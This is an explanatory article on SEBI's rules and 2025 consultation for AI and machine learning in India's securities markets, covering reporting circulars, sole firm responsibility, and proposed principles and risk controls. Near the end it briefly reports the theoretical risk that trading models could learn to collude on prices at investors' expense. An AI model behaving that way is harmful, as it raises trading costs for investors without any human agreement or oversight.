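# SEBI's 2025 consultation on responsible AI and machine learning in India's securities markets

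## Reporting duties and liability for AI tools, 2019 to early 2025

On 20 June 2025 the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the statutory regulator of India's securities markets, published a consultation paper, *Guidelines for responsible usage of AI/ML in Indian securities markets*. The paper proposed principles for how exchanges, brokers, mutual funds and other market participants should use artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning (ML), the branch of AI in which software learns rules from data. SEBI already had two sets of binding rules on AI. Since 2019 it has required firms to report the AI systems they use, and since February 2025 it has made them solely responsible for their AI tools, including those bought from vendors.

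SEBI regulates both the institutions that run the securities market and the firms that deal in it. The market infrastructure institutions are the stock exchanges, the clearing corporations (which ensure that buyers get their securities and sellers their money) and the depositories, which hold securities in electronic form. Intermediaries stand between investors and the market. They include stock brokers, portfolio managers and depository participants, the firms through which investors keep accounts at a depository. SEBI also regulates mutual funds and the companies that manage them.

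SEBI's documents differ in legal force. A regulation is law that SEBI makes under powers from Parliament, chiefly section 30 of the SEBI Act of 1992, and publishes in the Official Gazette. A circular is a binding direction to named classes of firm. SEBI used its power under section 11(1) of the same Act to issue the circulars containing the AI reporting rules. From time to time it gathers circulars into "master circulars". A consultation paper invites comments on a proposal and has no binding force. SEBI now generally consults this way before issuing a circular, as it explained in its *Consultation Paper on Draft Circular for Trading Software and Technology* of June 2026.

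India had no general AI statute when SEBI made these rules. Avasarala and Kunhambu (2025), in *SEBI's Consultation Paper and the winds of AI Governance*, say sector regulators have pushed for AI rules because of that gap and the government's reported reluctance to regulate AI heavily.

### The three reporting circulars of 2019

SEBI first applied its AI reporting requirements to brokers and depository participants. Its circular of 4 January 2019, *Reporting for Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Machine Learning (ML) applications and systems*, aimed to create an inventory of AI in the Indian markets, so that SEBI would understand how far firms had adopted it and be ready for any later policy. SEBI also wrote that most AI systems "are black boxes", and worried that a firm advertising a financial benefit from one could easily end up misleading investors.

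A system falls within the circular if it passes a test with two parts. The first looks at the system's job. Either the firm offers it to investors to help them invest or trade, or it spreads investment strategies and advice, or it carries out compliance work. The second looks at the place of AI in it: the firm must either present AI as part of a product it offers to the public, or use AI for compliance or management purposes. Annexure B to the circular then lists the technologies that count as AI or ML:

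1. language processing, sentiment analysis and text mining, with chatbots as an example;
2. neural networks of any scale;
3. supervised or unsupervised machine learning, with decision trees, random forests and gradient boosting among the examples;
4. statistical heuristics in place of step-by-step procedures, or clustering of data without preset categories;
5. any system that uses feedback to improve its parameters and acts on the improved values;
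6. any system that represents knowledge and maintains a knowledge base.

This definition is very broad, and SEBI added that the categories are not exhaustive. It covers decision trees, which can be as simple as a handful of yes-or-no questions. Under the fifth category, an order-routing program that changes how it splits large orders based on how previous ones were filled is an AI system, whatever the broker calls it. The sixth does not require learning at all, so a hand-written set of rules for checking identity documents might qualify. The breadth makes sense for an inventory, since a narrow definition written in 2019 would have become outdated. However, a small decision tree and a large language model can each appear as one line in a return, and only the firm's own description distinguishes them.

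The form takes one entry per system. A broker gives the area of use (order execution, advice, customer identification, anti-money-laundering checks, surveillance, compliance or something else). It also answers yes or no to whether the system initiates, routes or executes orders, whether it falls under discretionary portfolio management, whether it disseminates trading advice and whether it detects cyber attacks. The broker must also state what claims it has made about the AI, who built the system, whether the system audit includes it and what safeguards prevent abnormal behaviour.

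Brokers and depository participants had 15 calendar days from the end of each quarter to file. Exchanges and depositories then had until day 30 to send SEBI a consolidated report, which is less detailed than the returns it draws on. It lists each system's name, start date and area of use, along with the results of system audits and inspections, but has no column for claims or safeguards. Under this format, SEBI would not see the answers most relevant to its concern about misleading advertising unless it asked the exchange for them.

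SEBI extended the scheme twice in the following months through circulars with the same title, to market infrastructure institutions on 31 January 2019 and to mutual funds on 9 May 2019. These circulars kept the same list of technologies but changed the scope and the route for reporting to SEBI.

| Circular | Who reports | Systems in scope | Original route and deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 January 2019 | Stock brokers and depository participants | Investor-facing tools, advice and compliance systems | To the exchange or depository in 15 days; consolidated report to SEBI by day 30 |
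| 31 January 2019 | Exchanges, clearing corporations and depositories | AI for compliance or management purposes | Directly to SEBI in 15 days |
| 9 May 2019 | Mutual funds | As for brokers, plus internal use "for any other purpose" | To the Association of Mutual Funds in India in 15 days; consolidated report to SEBI by day 30 |

### How reporting works now

In December 2023 the National Stock Exchange of India (NSE), the country's largest exchange, cited a communication from SEBI in announcing that brokers would no longer file AI reports every quarter. Under *Change in submission timeline for reporting of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), members that use algorithm software now file every six months and all others once a year, still within 15 days of the period's end. The 2019 definition and form did not change.

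NSE repeated these terms on 1 April 2026 in *Reporting for Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Machine Learning (ML) applications and systems* (2026), which opened a filing window from 1 to 15 April. Algorithm users had to report on October 2025 to March 2026, and other members on the year to March 2026. On the same timetable, the algorithm users' next return was due by 15 October 2026. A broker that belongs to several exchanges files only with NSE, which passes the return on to the others.

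Using "algorithm software" affects only how often a broker files, not whether it has any AI to report. A broker that runs fixed-rule trading algorithms and uses no AI still files a nil return twice a year, declaring that it uses none. NSE requires a nil return from every active member without AI, and a member is active if it made even one trade during the period.

The requirement to file a nil return comes from the exchanges, not from the text of SEBI's January 2019 circular, which requires the form only from firms that use AI. SEBI told the exchanges to amend their byelaws, rules and regulations to implement the circular, and brokers must follow their exchange's rules as a condition of membership. NSE required nil returns by October 2022 at the latest, when its circular for the September quarter explicitly covered members that did not use AI. Other exchanges may well have required them earlier.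 Gupta and Rana (2025), in *SEBI's Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Machine Learning (ML) Reporting Framework*, date nil declarations at the smaller Metropolitan Stock Exchange to 2019, and that exchange did address its *Reminder for Reporting for Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Machine Learning (ML) applications* (2019) to all members. However, their history calls for some caution because it also describes half-yearly filing in 2019, when SEBI's circular called for quarterly returns.

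In 2022, NSE charged members Rs 10,000 (a little over 100 US dollars) for each quarter in which they missed the deadline for their AI return, and its October 2024 circular kept the same sum for each missed period. Its April 2026 circular names no amount and refers members to a penalty framework of 10 October 2025. All the exchanges adopted that framework together after a SEBI working group reviewed their differing penalties. According to Metropolitan Stock Exchange's *Joint Press Release on Ease of Doing Business* (2025), charges for some procedural lapses became "financial disincentives" instead of penalties. ABCAUS's *SEBI rationalizes standardises penalties on stock brokers by stock exchanges* reports that 90 violations still carry a penalty, seven of which now draw an advisory or warning the first time. A late AI return is still a breach, but the charge may no longer be Rs 10,000.

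SEBI appears satisfied with the original reporting schedule for exchanges, clearing corporations and depositories. Its draft *Circular for Market Infrastructure Institutions on common Information Technology related provisions*, released for comment in June 2026 as part of an exercise to cut compliance costs, keeps quarterly reporting within 15 days.

### From an inventory to an assignment of blame

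SEBI learned from firms' reports which tools they were using, but the reporting duties did not establish who was responsible when a tool went wrong. SEBI addressed that question in a consultation paper, *Proposed amendments with respect to assigning responsibility* (2024), published on 13 November 2024 and open for public comment until 28 November. SEBI accepted that AI could make firms more efficient and their decisions more accurate, but saw a "pressing need" to assign responsibility, partly to protect investors and partly to "bring in more seriousness" among firms that deploy these tools.

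The proposal went to SEBI's board in December 2024 with a memorandum, *Assigning responsibility for the use of artificial intelligence tools*, which summarised what SEBI had learned from nearly six years of reports. Brokers and depository participants were using AI for surveillance, order execution, customer identification and anti-money-laundering checks. Market infrastructure institutions used it for surveillance, risk management, data and behaviour analysis, cybersecurity and chatbots, and had begun to use generative AI to review documents and orders. Mutual funds reported using it for surveillance, customer service, cybersecurity and sorting customers into segments.

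SEBI published little from this inventory. It gives no count of firms or systems and no trend over time, and it does not say how many of the tools came from outside vendors, although the form has a question about this. The list omits robo-advisers, the example SEBI had used to justify the first circular, but this proves little because SEBI calls the list indicative.

The public version of the memorandum also withholds the comments on the November proposal and SEBI's analysis of them "for reasons of confidentiality". The best available clue to why SEBI changed the proposal is therefore a comparison of the draft with the final text. The draft applied to AI tools "specified by the Board", which suggested that SEBI would publish a list. The final regulations drop those words and apply without a list. The draft also made a firm responsible if a tool's output was relied on or dealt with, but didn't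 specify by whom. The final text specifies that the firm "relies upon or deals with" the output.

### The sole responsibility rule

SEBI notified the new rules on 6 February 2025. The main one is Regulation 16C, which the *Securities and Exchange Board of India (Intermediaries) (Amendment) Regulations, 2025* (2025) added to the general regulations for intermediaries. It applies to any "person regulated by the Board", which covers everyone registered under section 12 of the SEBI Act, the asset management companies of mutual funds, and the managers of alternative investment funds, infrastructure investment trusts and real estate investment trusts.

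Such a person, if it uses AI or ML tools to conduct its business and service its investors, is solely responsible under three heads:

- the privacy, security and integrity of investors' and stakeholders' data, including data it holds in a fiduciary capacity, throughout the process;
- the output of the tools it relies upon or deals with;
- compliance with applicable laws.

The rule applies whether the firm designed the tool or bought it, and "irrespective of the scale and scenario of adoption", so a small broker with one chatbot has the same responsibility as a large fund house with hundreds of models.

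The definition of AI tools differs from the 2019 list. It covers any application, program or executable system that a firm offers to investors or uses internally, whether to facilitate trading, spread advice or carry out its own activities, provided the firm portrays the tool as part of a public product or uses it for compliance, management "or other business purposes". The definition describes the software's purpose but does not specify what makes it AI. Annexure B belongs to the reporting circulars, and the final regulation omits draft wording that might have tied it to a similar list. This makes no difference for a chatbot or a neural network, but Regulation 16C does not settle whether a simple statistical model is covered. A prudent firm would treat anything it reports as AI as covered.

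SEBI may respond to a violation with any action it deems fit, including action under Chapter V of the same regulations, which covers suspending and cancelling registrations. The first part of 16C assigns responsibility but prescribes hardly any conduct, so it is unclear what would violate it. In practice SEBI would probably point to an underlying breach, such as a data leak or misleading advice, and use 16C to rule out the defence that a vendor's software was at fault.

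SEBI's *Securities Contracts (Regulation) (Stock Exchanges and Clearing Corporations) (Amendment) Regulations, 2025* (2025) added a near-identical rule for exchanges and clearing corporations, Regulation 39B, on the same day. It has the same three heads, but its definition refers to trading and settlement instead of investment advice. It has no separate enforcement clause, so SEBI must rely on its general powers over these institutions.

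In November 2024 SEBI had proposed a parallel Regulation 82B for depositories, in the same terms as the draft for exchanges, and the December memorandum listed it with the others for board approval. AZB & Partners' *SEBI Introduces Provisions in Relation to Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the February package as two notifications, one for exchanges and clearing corporations and one for intermediaries, with none for depositories. That omission may not exempt depositories, because they too need a registration under section 12 of the SEBI Act, so Regulation 16C arguably applies to them anyway.

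### A broker with a bought-in chatbot

Suppose a broker licenses a customer-service chatbot from a software company. A client who has bought shares for the day asks it how late she can sell them before the broker sells them for her. The chatbot answers 3.25 pm. But the broker's cut-off is 3.15 pm, when its system sells her shares at a poor price, and she loses Rs 40,000.

The broker is responsible to SEBI for the chatbot's wrong answer, even though a vendor supplied the chatbot, because the broker is a regulated person and the answer came from a tool it relies on to serve its clients. Regulation 16C contains no exception for a firm that chose its vendor carefully or could not have foreseen the error. If the chatbot had also leaked the client's account details through the vendor's servers, the broker would be responsible for that too, under the first head. SEBI has discretion over what action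 to take, so it might be more lenient if the broker chose and checked the tool carefully.

Regulation 16C does not provide for compensation, so to recover her Rs 40,000 the client would have to complain to the broker and, if that failed, use the ordinary channels for disputes between investors and brokers. The regulation should still help her, because it makes it harder for the broker to send her to the software company instead.

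Whether the broker can recover anything from the vendor depends on their contract. SEBI does not regulate the vendor under 16C, and "solely responsible" does not cancel a warranty or an indemnity. If the vendor promised accurate answers and capped its liability at Rs 25,000, the broker can claim up to that amount. If the error arose because the broker had supplied an old timetable, it may recover nothing. The broker remains responsible to SEBI in both cases, and would be even if an indemnity covered the whole loss. It therefore helps a broker to negotiate audit rights and indemnities before signing, when it still has some leverage.

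The broker should also have listed the chatbot in its return to the exchange, since chatbots appear by name in the first category of Annexure B. Neither the 2019 circular nor Regulation 16C requires the broker to tell the client that she is dealing with an AI system. Investment advisers and research analysts are also subject to their own regulations, which SEBI revised in December 2024 and supplemented with guidelines in January 2025. Any specific duty on them to tell clients how far they use AI would be in those texts. SEBI addressed disclosure for market participants in general in the June 2025 paper.

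## The June 2025 proposals on governance, testing, disclosure, fairness and data

Before writing the June 2025 paper, SEBI asked a working group to study best practice in India and abroad, prepare guidelines for the use of AI and ML, and address the concerns that such use raises. The group reviewed existing guidelines, heard exchanges, brokers and mutual funds describe their own use of AI, and settled its recommendations over several rounds of discussion. SEBI put the group's report before its Committee on Financial and Regulatory Technologies. It then wrote the paper based on the report, the committee's suggestions, talks with market participants and internal deliberations. The paper does not name the group's members. The public had three weeks, until 11 July 2025, to comment.

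SEBI was still preparing final guidelines on 21 November 2026, according to Business Today's *SEBI's AI rules* (2026), so the duties described below remain proposals.

In their presentations, brokers told the group that they use AI to recommend products and to estimate which products a client is likely to buy. SEBI's board memorandum of December 2024 mentions neither use. Exchanges reported two uses beyond those in the memorandum: analysing social media and automating data entry for members' compliance. Mutual funds listed much the same uses as in the memorandum.

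The group based its principles partly on the seven broad principles for responsible AI published in 2021 by NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank. It took far more from *The use of artificial intelligence and machine learning by market intermediaries* (2021), a report by the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the global association of market regulators. SEBI reprints the report's six measures, and many of its own proposals repeat IOSCO's sentences almost word for word.

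### What counts as AI

The definition of AI, also largely IOSCO's, is the study of methods for making computers mimic human decisions to solve problems. Machine learning differs, on SEBI's definition, in that developers train a system instead of programming it explicitly. SEBI adds in a footnote that it uses "model" interchangeably with application, algorithm, tool and technique.

These descriptions are hard to use to decide whether a program counts as AI. A program that buys a share whenever it falls 5% below its monthly average arguably mimics a human decision, though it learns nothing. For its 2024 surveys, IOSCO chose a definition with a clearer boundary, under which an AI system infers from its input how to generate outputs. It reproduced that definition in *Artificial Intelligence in Capital Markets* (2025). SEBI has now described AI in three ways, counting the 2019 list and the February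 2025 regulations, and a firm cannot assume that a tool outside one description is outside the others.

### Governance

The governance principle, in paragraph 5.1, is the longest of the five, with 13 points. A firm would need an internal team with the skills to oversee its models' performance, testing and security for as long as it uses them. The team would document each model's development, validation and versions, and be able to replay past runs to diagnose faults. It would also challenge the models' outputs, especially when markets are under stress. An inspector could ask for the model files and a record of the outputs the team questioned. SEBI sets no minimum team size or qualifications, so it is unclear whether one competent employee would be enough at a small broker that rents a single chatbot.

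The firm would designate senior management with "appropriate technical knowledge and experience" to oversee the models from development to monitoring. This is stricter than the IOSCO guidance, which lets senior managers who lack technical knowledge appoint a suitable senior colleague to help them while they keep ultimate accountability. SEBI does not mention that option, and many brokerages may have no senior manager with the required knowledge and experience.

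The team would also write procedures for errors and a fallback plan for each AI application. Staff might take over customer queries if a chatbot fails. A broker might return to a fixed schedule if its model for splitting large orders fails. The written plan is the obvious evidence of compliance. SEBI does not ask firms to rehearse the plan or set a recovery time.

A firm that buys AI would need a contract stating what the vendor does, how the firm will measure the vendor's performance and what remedies apply if that performance is poor. The firm would also have to monitor the vendor, which should produce a record of performance reports and complaints. SEBI treats the vendor's service as the firm's own, in line with the sole responsibility rule. It does not address small brokers that accept a large technology company's standard terms and cannot negotiate performance indicators.

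Under one of the firmer proposals, people with no role in developing a system would audit it and its uses, and the firm would send their findings to SEBI. The auditors could be employees, since SEBI does not ask for outside ones. If a firm buys a model, the staff who chose it and set it up could apparently audit it themselves, because they did not develop it. SEBI does not set an audit standard or say how often audits should happen.

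Firms would also keep logs "with full verbosity", detailed enough to reconstruct events in order. For an order-execution model, that would mean recording the market data it received, the version running, each order sent and any human override, with the time of each. SEBI does not say how long firms should keep the logs, although its testing proposals set a period for keeping input and output data.

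Some of the governance proposals are too vague to check. SEBI proposes that firms ensure ethical outcomes "against clearly defined rules and practices" but does not provide any. It also proposes that firms be able to switch between "manual feedback or auto feedback". This may mean that staff can stop a model from learning from its own results and correct it by hand, but the paper does not explain the phrase.

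### Accuracy results

Firms would review their models periodically and send SEBI "accuracy results", because a model that learns from live data can change after deployment. SEBI does not define accuracy. The usual definition, the share of cases a model gets right, can be badly misleading when the cases that matter are rare.

The accuracy figures sent to SEBI could make a useless surveillance model look better than one that catches most manipulation. Suppose 10 of 10,000 orders are manipulative. A model that flags no orders is right about 9,990 of them, so its accuracy is 99.9%. A model that catches 8 of the 10 but also flags 40 honest orders makes 42 mistakes, so its accuracy is only 99.58%.

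Two other measures show the difference between the models. Recall is the share of manipulative orders that a model catches, which is zero for the first model and 80% for the second. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, which for the second model is 8 out of 48, or about 17%. SEBI would need both measures, because a model could reach perfect recall by flagging every order.

Testing a chatbot's accuracy requires someone to decide which questions to ask and who marks the answers. For a model that picks shares, accuracy might mean how often it correctly predicts the direction of a price, but a model that is usually right can still lose money if it is wrong about the largest price moves. Until SEBI names a measure for each kind of use, firms can choose measures that make their models look good, and SEBI cannot compare their results.

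### Testing

Paragraph 5.3 would have firms test a model before deploying it, in an environment separate from their live systems and under both normal and stressed market conditions. A broker might run an execution model on prices from an ordinary week and then from a crash, and keep the scenarios and results as evidence. SEBI does not specify the scenarios or a pass mark.

Severe market stress is also rare in the data. SEBI suggests training models on datasets large enough to include extreme events, but IOSCO pointed out in 2025 that the available data may contain too few crises, and none that resemble the next one. A model could therefore pass a test based on the last crash and still perform badly in a new one.

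SEBI would add shadow testing, in which a firm runs the new model on copies of live inputs while the existing process continues to make the decisions. The firm compares the two sets of results and switches over only if it is satisfied. The comparison is good evidence because it uses today's clients and markets instead of historical data. But SEBI does not say how long the test should last, and the test cannot measure how far the new model's orders would have moved prices, because those orders never reach the market. Shadow testing also brings real client data into a test system, where the proposed rules on access and masking would matter.

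After deployment, firms would monitor models continuously, since a subtle shift in conditions can make a model behave in inexplicable ways. SEBI does not define "continuously", which could mean every second or every month, though a monthly check would be too late for an order-execution model. When IOSCO consulted on the same wording, a few respondents said they did not take it to require real-time monitoring.

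Firms would store input and output data for at least five years, one of the few proposals with a specific number. These records would let SEBI investigate a complaint long after the event. Firms would also hold a large amount of sensitive data, since clients may discuss their income, debts and family with a chatbot.

### Documenting a model that a firm cannot inspect

The hardest testing duty for firms to meet is documenting the logic of their models so that outcomes are "explainable, traceable and repeatable". The same three words appear in IOSCO's 2021 summary of 2019 guidance from Abu Dhabi's financial regulator for robo-advisers, firms that manage investments automatically. Under that guidance, robo-advisers had to explain an algorithm's "decision tree or logic", which was reasonable because, according to IOSCO, most of them used simple rules.

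A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, has no decision tree to write down. In a 2025 report, IOSCO concluded that it is difficult or impossible to explain how such a model computes an output from an input. IOSCO added that the same input does not always produce the same output, that new versions can behave differently from old ones, and that vendors often do not disclose their training data. SEBI belonged to the working group that produced the report, which IOSCO published three months before SEBI's paper.

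A broker that rents such a model could still document a good deal:

- the model's name and version, its settings and the date of each change;
- the standing instructions the broker gives it and the documents it draws on;
- the filters on its answers and the cases that go to a human;
- its answers to a fixed set of test questions, repeated after every update;
- the full record of what clients asked and what it answered.

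With these records, the broker could trace an answer to the question asked, the model version and the source document. Reproducing the same answer is harder, since the right settings can make outputs more consistent, but only while the vendor keeps the old version available. A broker that ran a downloadable model on its own servers could at least preserve the old version.

The records are weakest on explanation, because they describe the model's surroundings and behaviour but not its internal logic. SEBI does not define "explainable", so whether these records would satisfy it is unclear. A 2018 study by BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, which IOSCO summarised, workably defines the term as the ability to determine the main factors behind an individual decision. A firm can partly do this from outside the model, by changing one fact in a client's profile at a time and recording when the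 recommendation changes. If SEBI insisted on a full account of the internal logic, firms could hardly use language models for client work. SEBI seems unlikely to intend this, because it discusses the new uses these models have made possible without objecting to them.

### Disclosure and complaints

Under paragraph 5.2, a firm should tell clients when it uses AI in operations that may directly affect them. SEBI's examples are algorithmic trading, including the selection of trading algorithms; asset and portfolio management; and advisory and support services, which presumably include chatbots. The list is not exhaustive, and it is hard to say whether the paragraph covers a model that estimates which clients will buy a product. Such a model gives no advice, but it may determine whom the broker's sales staff call and what they offer.

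The disclosure would cover the product's features, purpose, risks and limitations, the model's accuracy results, any fees, and the quality of the data behind its decisions. It would have to be in language clients can understand. Firms could easily document compliance by keeping a dated copy of each notice and a record of who received it. SEBI does not say whether one notice at account opening is enough or whether firms must tell clients each time they deal with an AI system. These duties would apply across the market, in addition to those that investment advisers and research analysts already have.

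Two of the items could do more harm than good. An accuracy figure without a defined measure could serve as advertising, which is close to the problem SEBI wanted to prevent in 2019. A firm that rents a language model may know almost nothing about the model's training data, so it could honestly report only on the data it supplied.

Complaints about AI would go through SEBI's existing grievance system. SEBI proposes no right to an explanation or to human review. A client who believes a model gave her unsuitable advice would complain as she would about a human adviser. The stored inputs and outputs would be her best evidence, but SEBI does not propose to give her access to them.

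### Fairness and client data

Paragraph 5.4 states that models should not favour one group of clients over another or discriminate between groups. Read literally, this goes too far, because good advice for a 25-year-old differs from good advice for a pensioner. IOSCO avoided this problem by asking firms to remove "unjustifiable" biases from their data. SEBI reused most of IOSCO's sentence but left out the word "unjustifiable".

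In practice a firm would check the quality, relevance and completeness of its data, look for biases, and keep the results. It might also train its data scientists to recognise biases. IOSCO also wanted firms to analyse outputs for discrimination, but SEBI's version concentrates on the data. The difference matters when a firm rents a model, because it can examine the outputs but not the training data. A broker could put the same 200 questions to its chatbot in English and in Tamil and compare the error rates. SEBI does not specify which groups to compare or how large a gap it would tolerate.

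The fairness principle concerns how clients are treated relative to each other. None of the five principles specifically addresses a model that favours the firm over its clients. The omission is surprising because IOSCO had warned that a poorly understood model might steer investors towards unsuitable products that benefit the firm, and brokers had just told the working group that they use AI to recommend products. Existing conduct rules may cover the conflict.

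On privacy and security, SEBI mostly points to existing law. Firms would need a clear policy for the data their models use, and would have to handle personal data as the law requires and report breaches and technical glitches through existing channels. The governance section adds rules on data ownership, access and encryption, and requires a record of every request to unmask data. SEBI does not address whether a vendor may train its own models on client data, so a firm would have to settle that in the contract.

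### Comparison with IOSCO's 2021 measures

| IOSCO measure | SEBI's version | Main differences |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Senior management oversight | 5.1(d) | Omits sign-off on first deployment and substantial updates |
| 2. Testing and monitoring | 5.3 | Adds shadow testing and five-year storage |
| 3. Skills and expertise | 5.1(a) and (b) | Omits due diligence on vendors by compliance and risk staff |
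| 4. Vendor oversight | 5.1(e) | Treats the vendor's service as the firm's own |
| 5. Disclosure to clients and regulators | 5.2, 5.1(f) and 5.1(h) | Lists what clients should learn; sends accuracy results and audit findings to SEBI |
| 6. Data quality and bias | 5.4 | Adds a general duty of fairness |

SEBI follows IOSCO most closely on vendors, testing and data quality. Its additions mainly give the regulator information. IOSCO left each regulator to decide what firms should report, and SEBI proposed that they report accuracy results and audit findings.

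The most important omission is IOSCO's call for a named senior person to approve a model before its first use and before any substantial update. SEBI would have a senior manager oversee deployment, but nobody would have to record a decision to go ahead. If a model later caused losses, SEBI might find plenty of documentation but no evidence of who had judged the model ready. IOSCO's explanatory text also called for new tests after any material change and for a tested kill switch, which shuts a model down at once, but SEBI's five principles include neither. The kill switch may return, because SEBI's chairman, Tuhin Kanta Pandey, listed it among the contents of the final guidelines in October 2026, according to IANS's *SEBI plans graded broker compliance, AI sandbox and corporate bond market reforms* (2026).

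IOSCO wrote its measures for regulators, who would turn them into rules suited to their own markets. SEBI kept much of the same general language even though it was addressing firms directly. It calls the result "high-level principles" to guide firms, but switches between "should" and "shall" without explaining the difference. It uses "shall" for the audit and for every duty to send information to SEBI, but only "should" in the sections on testing and fairness. The stronger word is not reserved for the more important duties. For example, a firm "shall" record a request to unmask data, but "should" tell a client that AI manages her portfolio. If SEBI carried this wording into a binding circular, firms could argue that the "should" provisions were only advice.

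IOSCO also made proportionality its overarching principle, so that duties would vary with a model's complexity, autonomy and likely effect on clients and markets. SEBI proposes lighter requirements for internal uses, but its five principles would apply equally to all client-facing uses, so a two-person advisory firm with a chatbot would have the same list of duties as a fund house whose models manage billions of rupees.

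The 2021 measures were already becoming dated when SEBI adopted them, since they predate the spread of large language models. In May 2026, almost a year after SEBI's paper, IOSCO published a toolkit for supervisors that covers generative AI and AI agents. It includes sample questions for firms about governance, vendors, disclosure and record-keeping. The toolkit is not binding, as Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026) explains.

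## The lighter rules for internal uses and the proposed controls on market-wide risks

SEBI's main concession to proportionality is in paragraph 6 of the paper, which proposes a "regulatory lite" framework for any use of AI except in business operations that may directly affect customers. Its examples are internal compliance, surveillance and advanced cybersecurity tools. For these uses, SEBI suggests applying only points 5.1(a), 5.1(f), 5.1(i) and 5.1(n), and all of 5.3 and 5.5.

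### What the lighter tier keeps and drops

The lighter tier is still demanding. A firm would need a skilled internal team, periodic reviews and accuracy results for SEBI. It would also have to follow all the proposals on testing, privacy and security, including shadow testing and the five-year storage of inputs and outputs. The following duties would fall away:

- challenging the model's outputs (5.1(b));
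- procedures for errors and a fallback plan (5.1(c));
- a responsible senior manager (5.1(d));
- vendor contracts and monitoring (5.1(e));
- data governance rules (5.1(g));
- an independent audit (5.1(h));
- ethical outcomes and control over a model's feedback (5.1(j) and (l));
- detailed logs (5.1(k));
- disclosure to clients (5.2);
- the fairness principle (5.4).

SEBI wants to keep point 5.1(n) for internal uses, but the list in 5.1 ends at (m). It probably meant (m), which requires models to comply with existing law, because that is the last point on the list and makes sense for every system. If this reading is wrong, it makes little difference, since the law applies to internal tools anyway.

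The mistake casts some doubt on the other letters. If SEBI deleted a point from an earlier draft, every later point would have moved up by one letter. Point (i), which the lighter tier keeps, asks firms to respect users' autonomy and diverse cultural backgrounds, which seems an odd requirement for a tool that detects malware. The point just before it is the independent audit. SEBI may have meant to keep the audit for internal tools, but this is only a guess, and the printed text doesn't require it.

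The sole responsibility rule applies in both tiers because SEBI attached it to any use of AI tools by a firm. A broker that buys a surveillance model would be responsible for its output, even though the lighter tier would not require the vendor contract that could help the broker recover its losses.

### Three tools at one broker

A broker might use one AI model to recommend shares to clients, another to detect market manipulation in their orders and a third to check the identity documents of people opening accounts.

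The recommendation tool belongs in the full tier because SEBI lists advisory services among the operations that may directly affect customers. The broker would therefore have to meet all the requirements, including those for a senior manager and client disclosure.

The manipulation detector belongs in the lighter tier because SEBI names surveillance as an example. It can still affect clients, since the broker might question an honest client or restrict her account if the model flags her orders. SEBI does not explain its reasoning, but it may regard that effect as indirect because an employee normally looks at the alert before anyone acts on it.

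The document checker could fall into either tier. Checking identities is a compliance task, which suggests the lighter tier. But if the model rejects a genuine document and blocks the application, it directly prevents someone from investing. SEBI's examples for the two tiers don't mention identity checks or account opening. The wording is also hard to apply here, because a rejected applicant may not yet be a "customer" or "client".

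The choice of tier matters if, for example, the model wrongly rejects 2% of applicants with new identity cards and 8% of those with an older design. In the full tier, the fairness principle would give SEBI a reason to object, and detailed logs would help the broker find the cause. The lighter tier includes neither. The broker could perhaps strengthen its case for the lighter tier by having staff review every rejection, but SEBI does not say whether human review changes a tool's tier. Until it does, it is safer to treat a model that can block an application by itself as customer-facing.

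### Customer contact and potential harm

*Corporate Amicus* (2025), the newsletter of the law firm Lakshmikumaran & Sridharan, calls the distinction between customer-facing and back-office models prudent. It is easy to apply in most cases. Clients usually cannot check the AI systems they deal with, while a firm has its own reasons to want its cybersecurity tools to work.

Customer contact is a poor measure of how much harm a model can do. If a support chatbot gives 50 clients the wrong deadline and each loses Rs 2,000, the total loss is Rs 100,000. If an exchange's surveillance model misses a scheme to inflate the price of a small company's shares, and 20,000 investors each lose Rs 5,000 when the price collapses, the total is Rs 100 million, a thousand times as much. Yet under SEBI's proposal, only the chatbot would need a fallback plan, an independent audit and a responsible senior manager.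 Existing system audits may close part of the gap.

IOSCO warned in 2025 that relying too heavily on AI to monitor markets could disrupt market infrastructure, especially during a large cyberattack or if manipulators keep adapting to avoid detection. A fallback plan would be most useful in those conditions.

SEBI's list of customer-facing operations doesn't fully match the customer test, because it includes algorithmic and high-frequency trading without excluding firms that trade only with their own money. These firms have no clients, but their algorithms can still move prices for everyone else. Putting them in the full tier makes sense only if SEBI also cares about harm to the market.

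A test based on risk would avoid some of these problems. IOSCO found that firms seemed to apply less oversight to low-risk uses than to systems that face customers, directly affect business processes or matter to decisions. Under such a test, an exchange's surveillance model would rank high and a chatbot that helps clients find forms would rank low. Singapore's regulator also lets financial institutions vary their approach in proportion to their risk profiles, according to Central Banking's *Singapore issues guidelines for ‘responsible use’ of AI* (2026). The drawback is that firms would have to judge risk themselves and might understate it. SEBI may be moving towards a risk-based test. Dewan wrote in the August 2026 column *AI Roulette* that the final framework was expected to set requirements according to the risk of each use.

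### The six risks in Annexure B

The five principles mostly concern what happens inside one firm. In Annexure B, SEBI lists six risks that could spread across the market and suggests three or four controls for each. Market participants "may refer" to these controls, so a firm that ignored them would not breach anything in the proposal.

The first risk is malicious use. Generative AI makes it easy to fake a company's accounts or a video of its chief executive announcing a takeover. If investors believe the fake and buy shares, the price rises and the fraudster sells shares bought earlier. In a study by the Ontario Securities Commission, cited by IOSCO, participants invested 22% more in AI-enhanced scams than in conventional ones. SEBI suggests digital signatures and watermarks on AI-generated content, reports of suspicious activity and campaigns to educate investors. Watermarks will not stop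 a fraudster who uses a tool that doesn't add them. Signatures on genuine company announcements might help more, because investors could then distrust any that were unsigned.

Concentration risk arises when many firms depend on the same few AI providers. If one provider's service fails during trading hours, dozens of brokers might lose their chatbots and order-handling tools at once. SEBI suggests that firms report their vendors' names and use several suppliers. It might also designate dominant providers as critical and ask firms that use their applications for more frequent performance results and audit findings. SEBI says it could monitor critical vendors for resilience, but doesn't say what power it would use. IOSCO noted that its members do not directly regulate most technology providers.

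Herding can harm a market even when every model works as designed. If many funds use similar models and data, they may all sell at once, and prices then fall further than the news justifies because few buyers are left. A separate risk is collusion, in which trading models that adapt to each other's behaviour might learn not to offer better prices because their firms all earn more that way. Investors would then pay more to trade, even though no human had agreed to fix prices. In March 2025 IOSCO called the evidence for this risk theoretical, having found no sign that firms were using complex AI systems at scale in trading. SEBI's proposed controls are varied models and data, monitoring by exchanges, audits for collusive patterns, and circuit breakers, which halt trading after a sharp price move.

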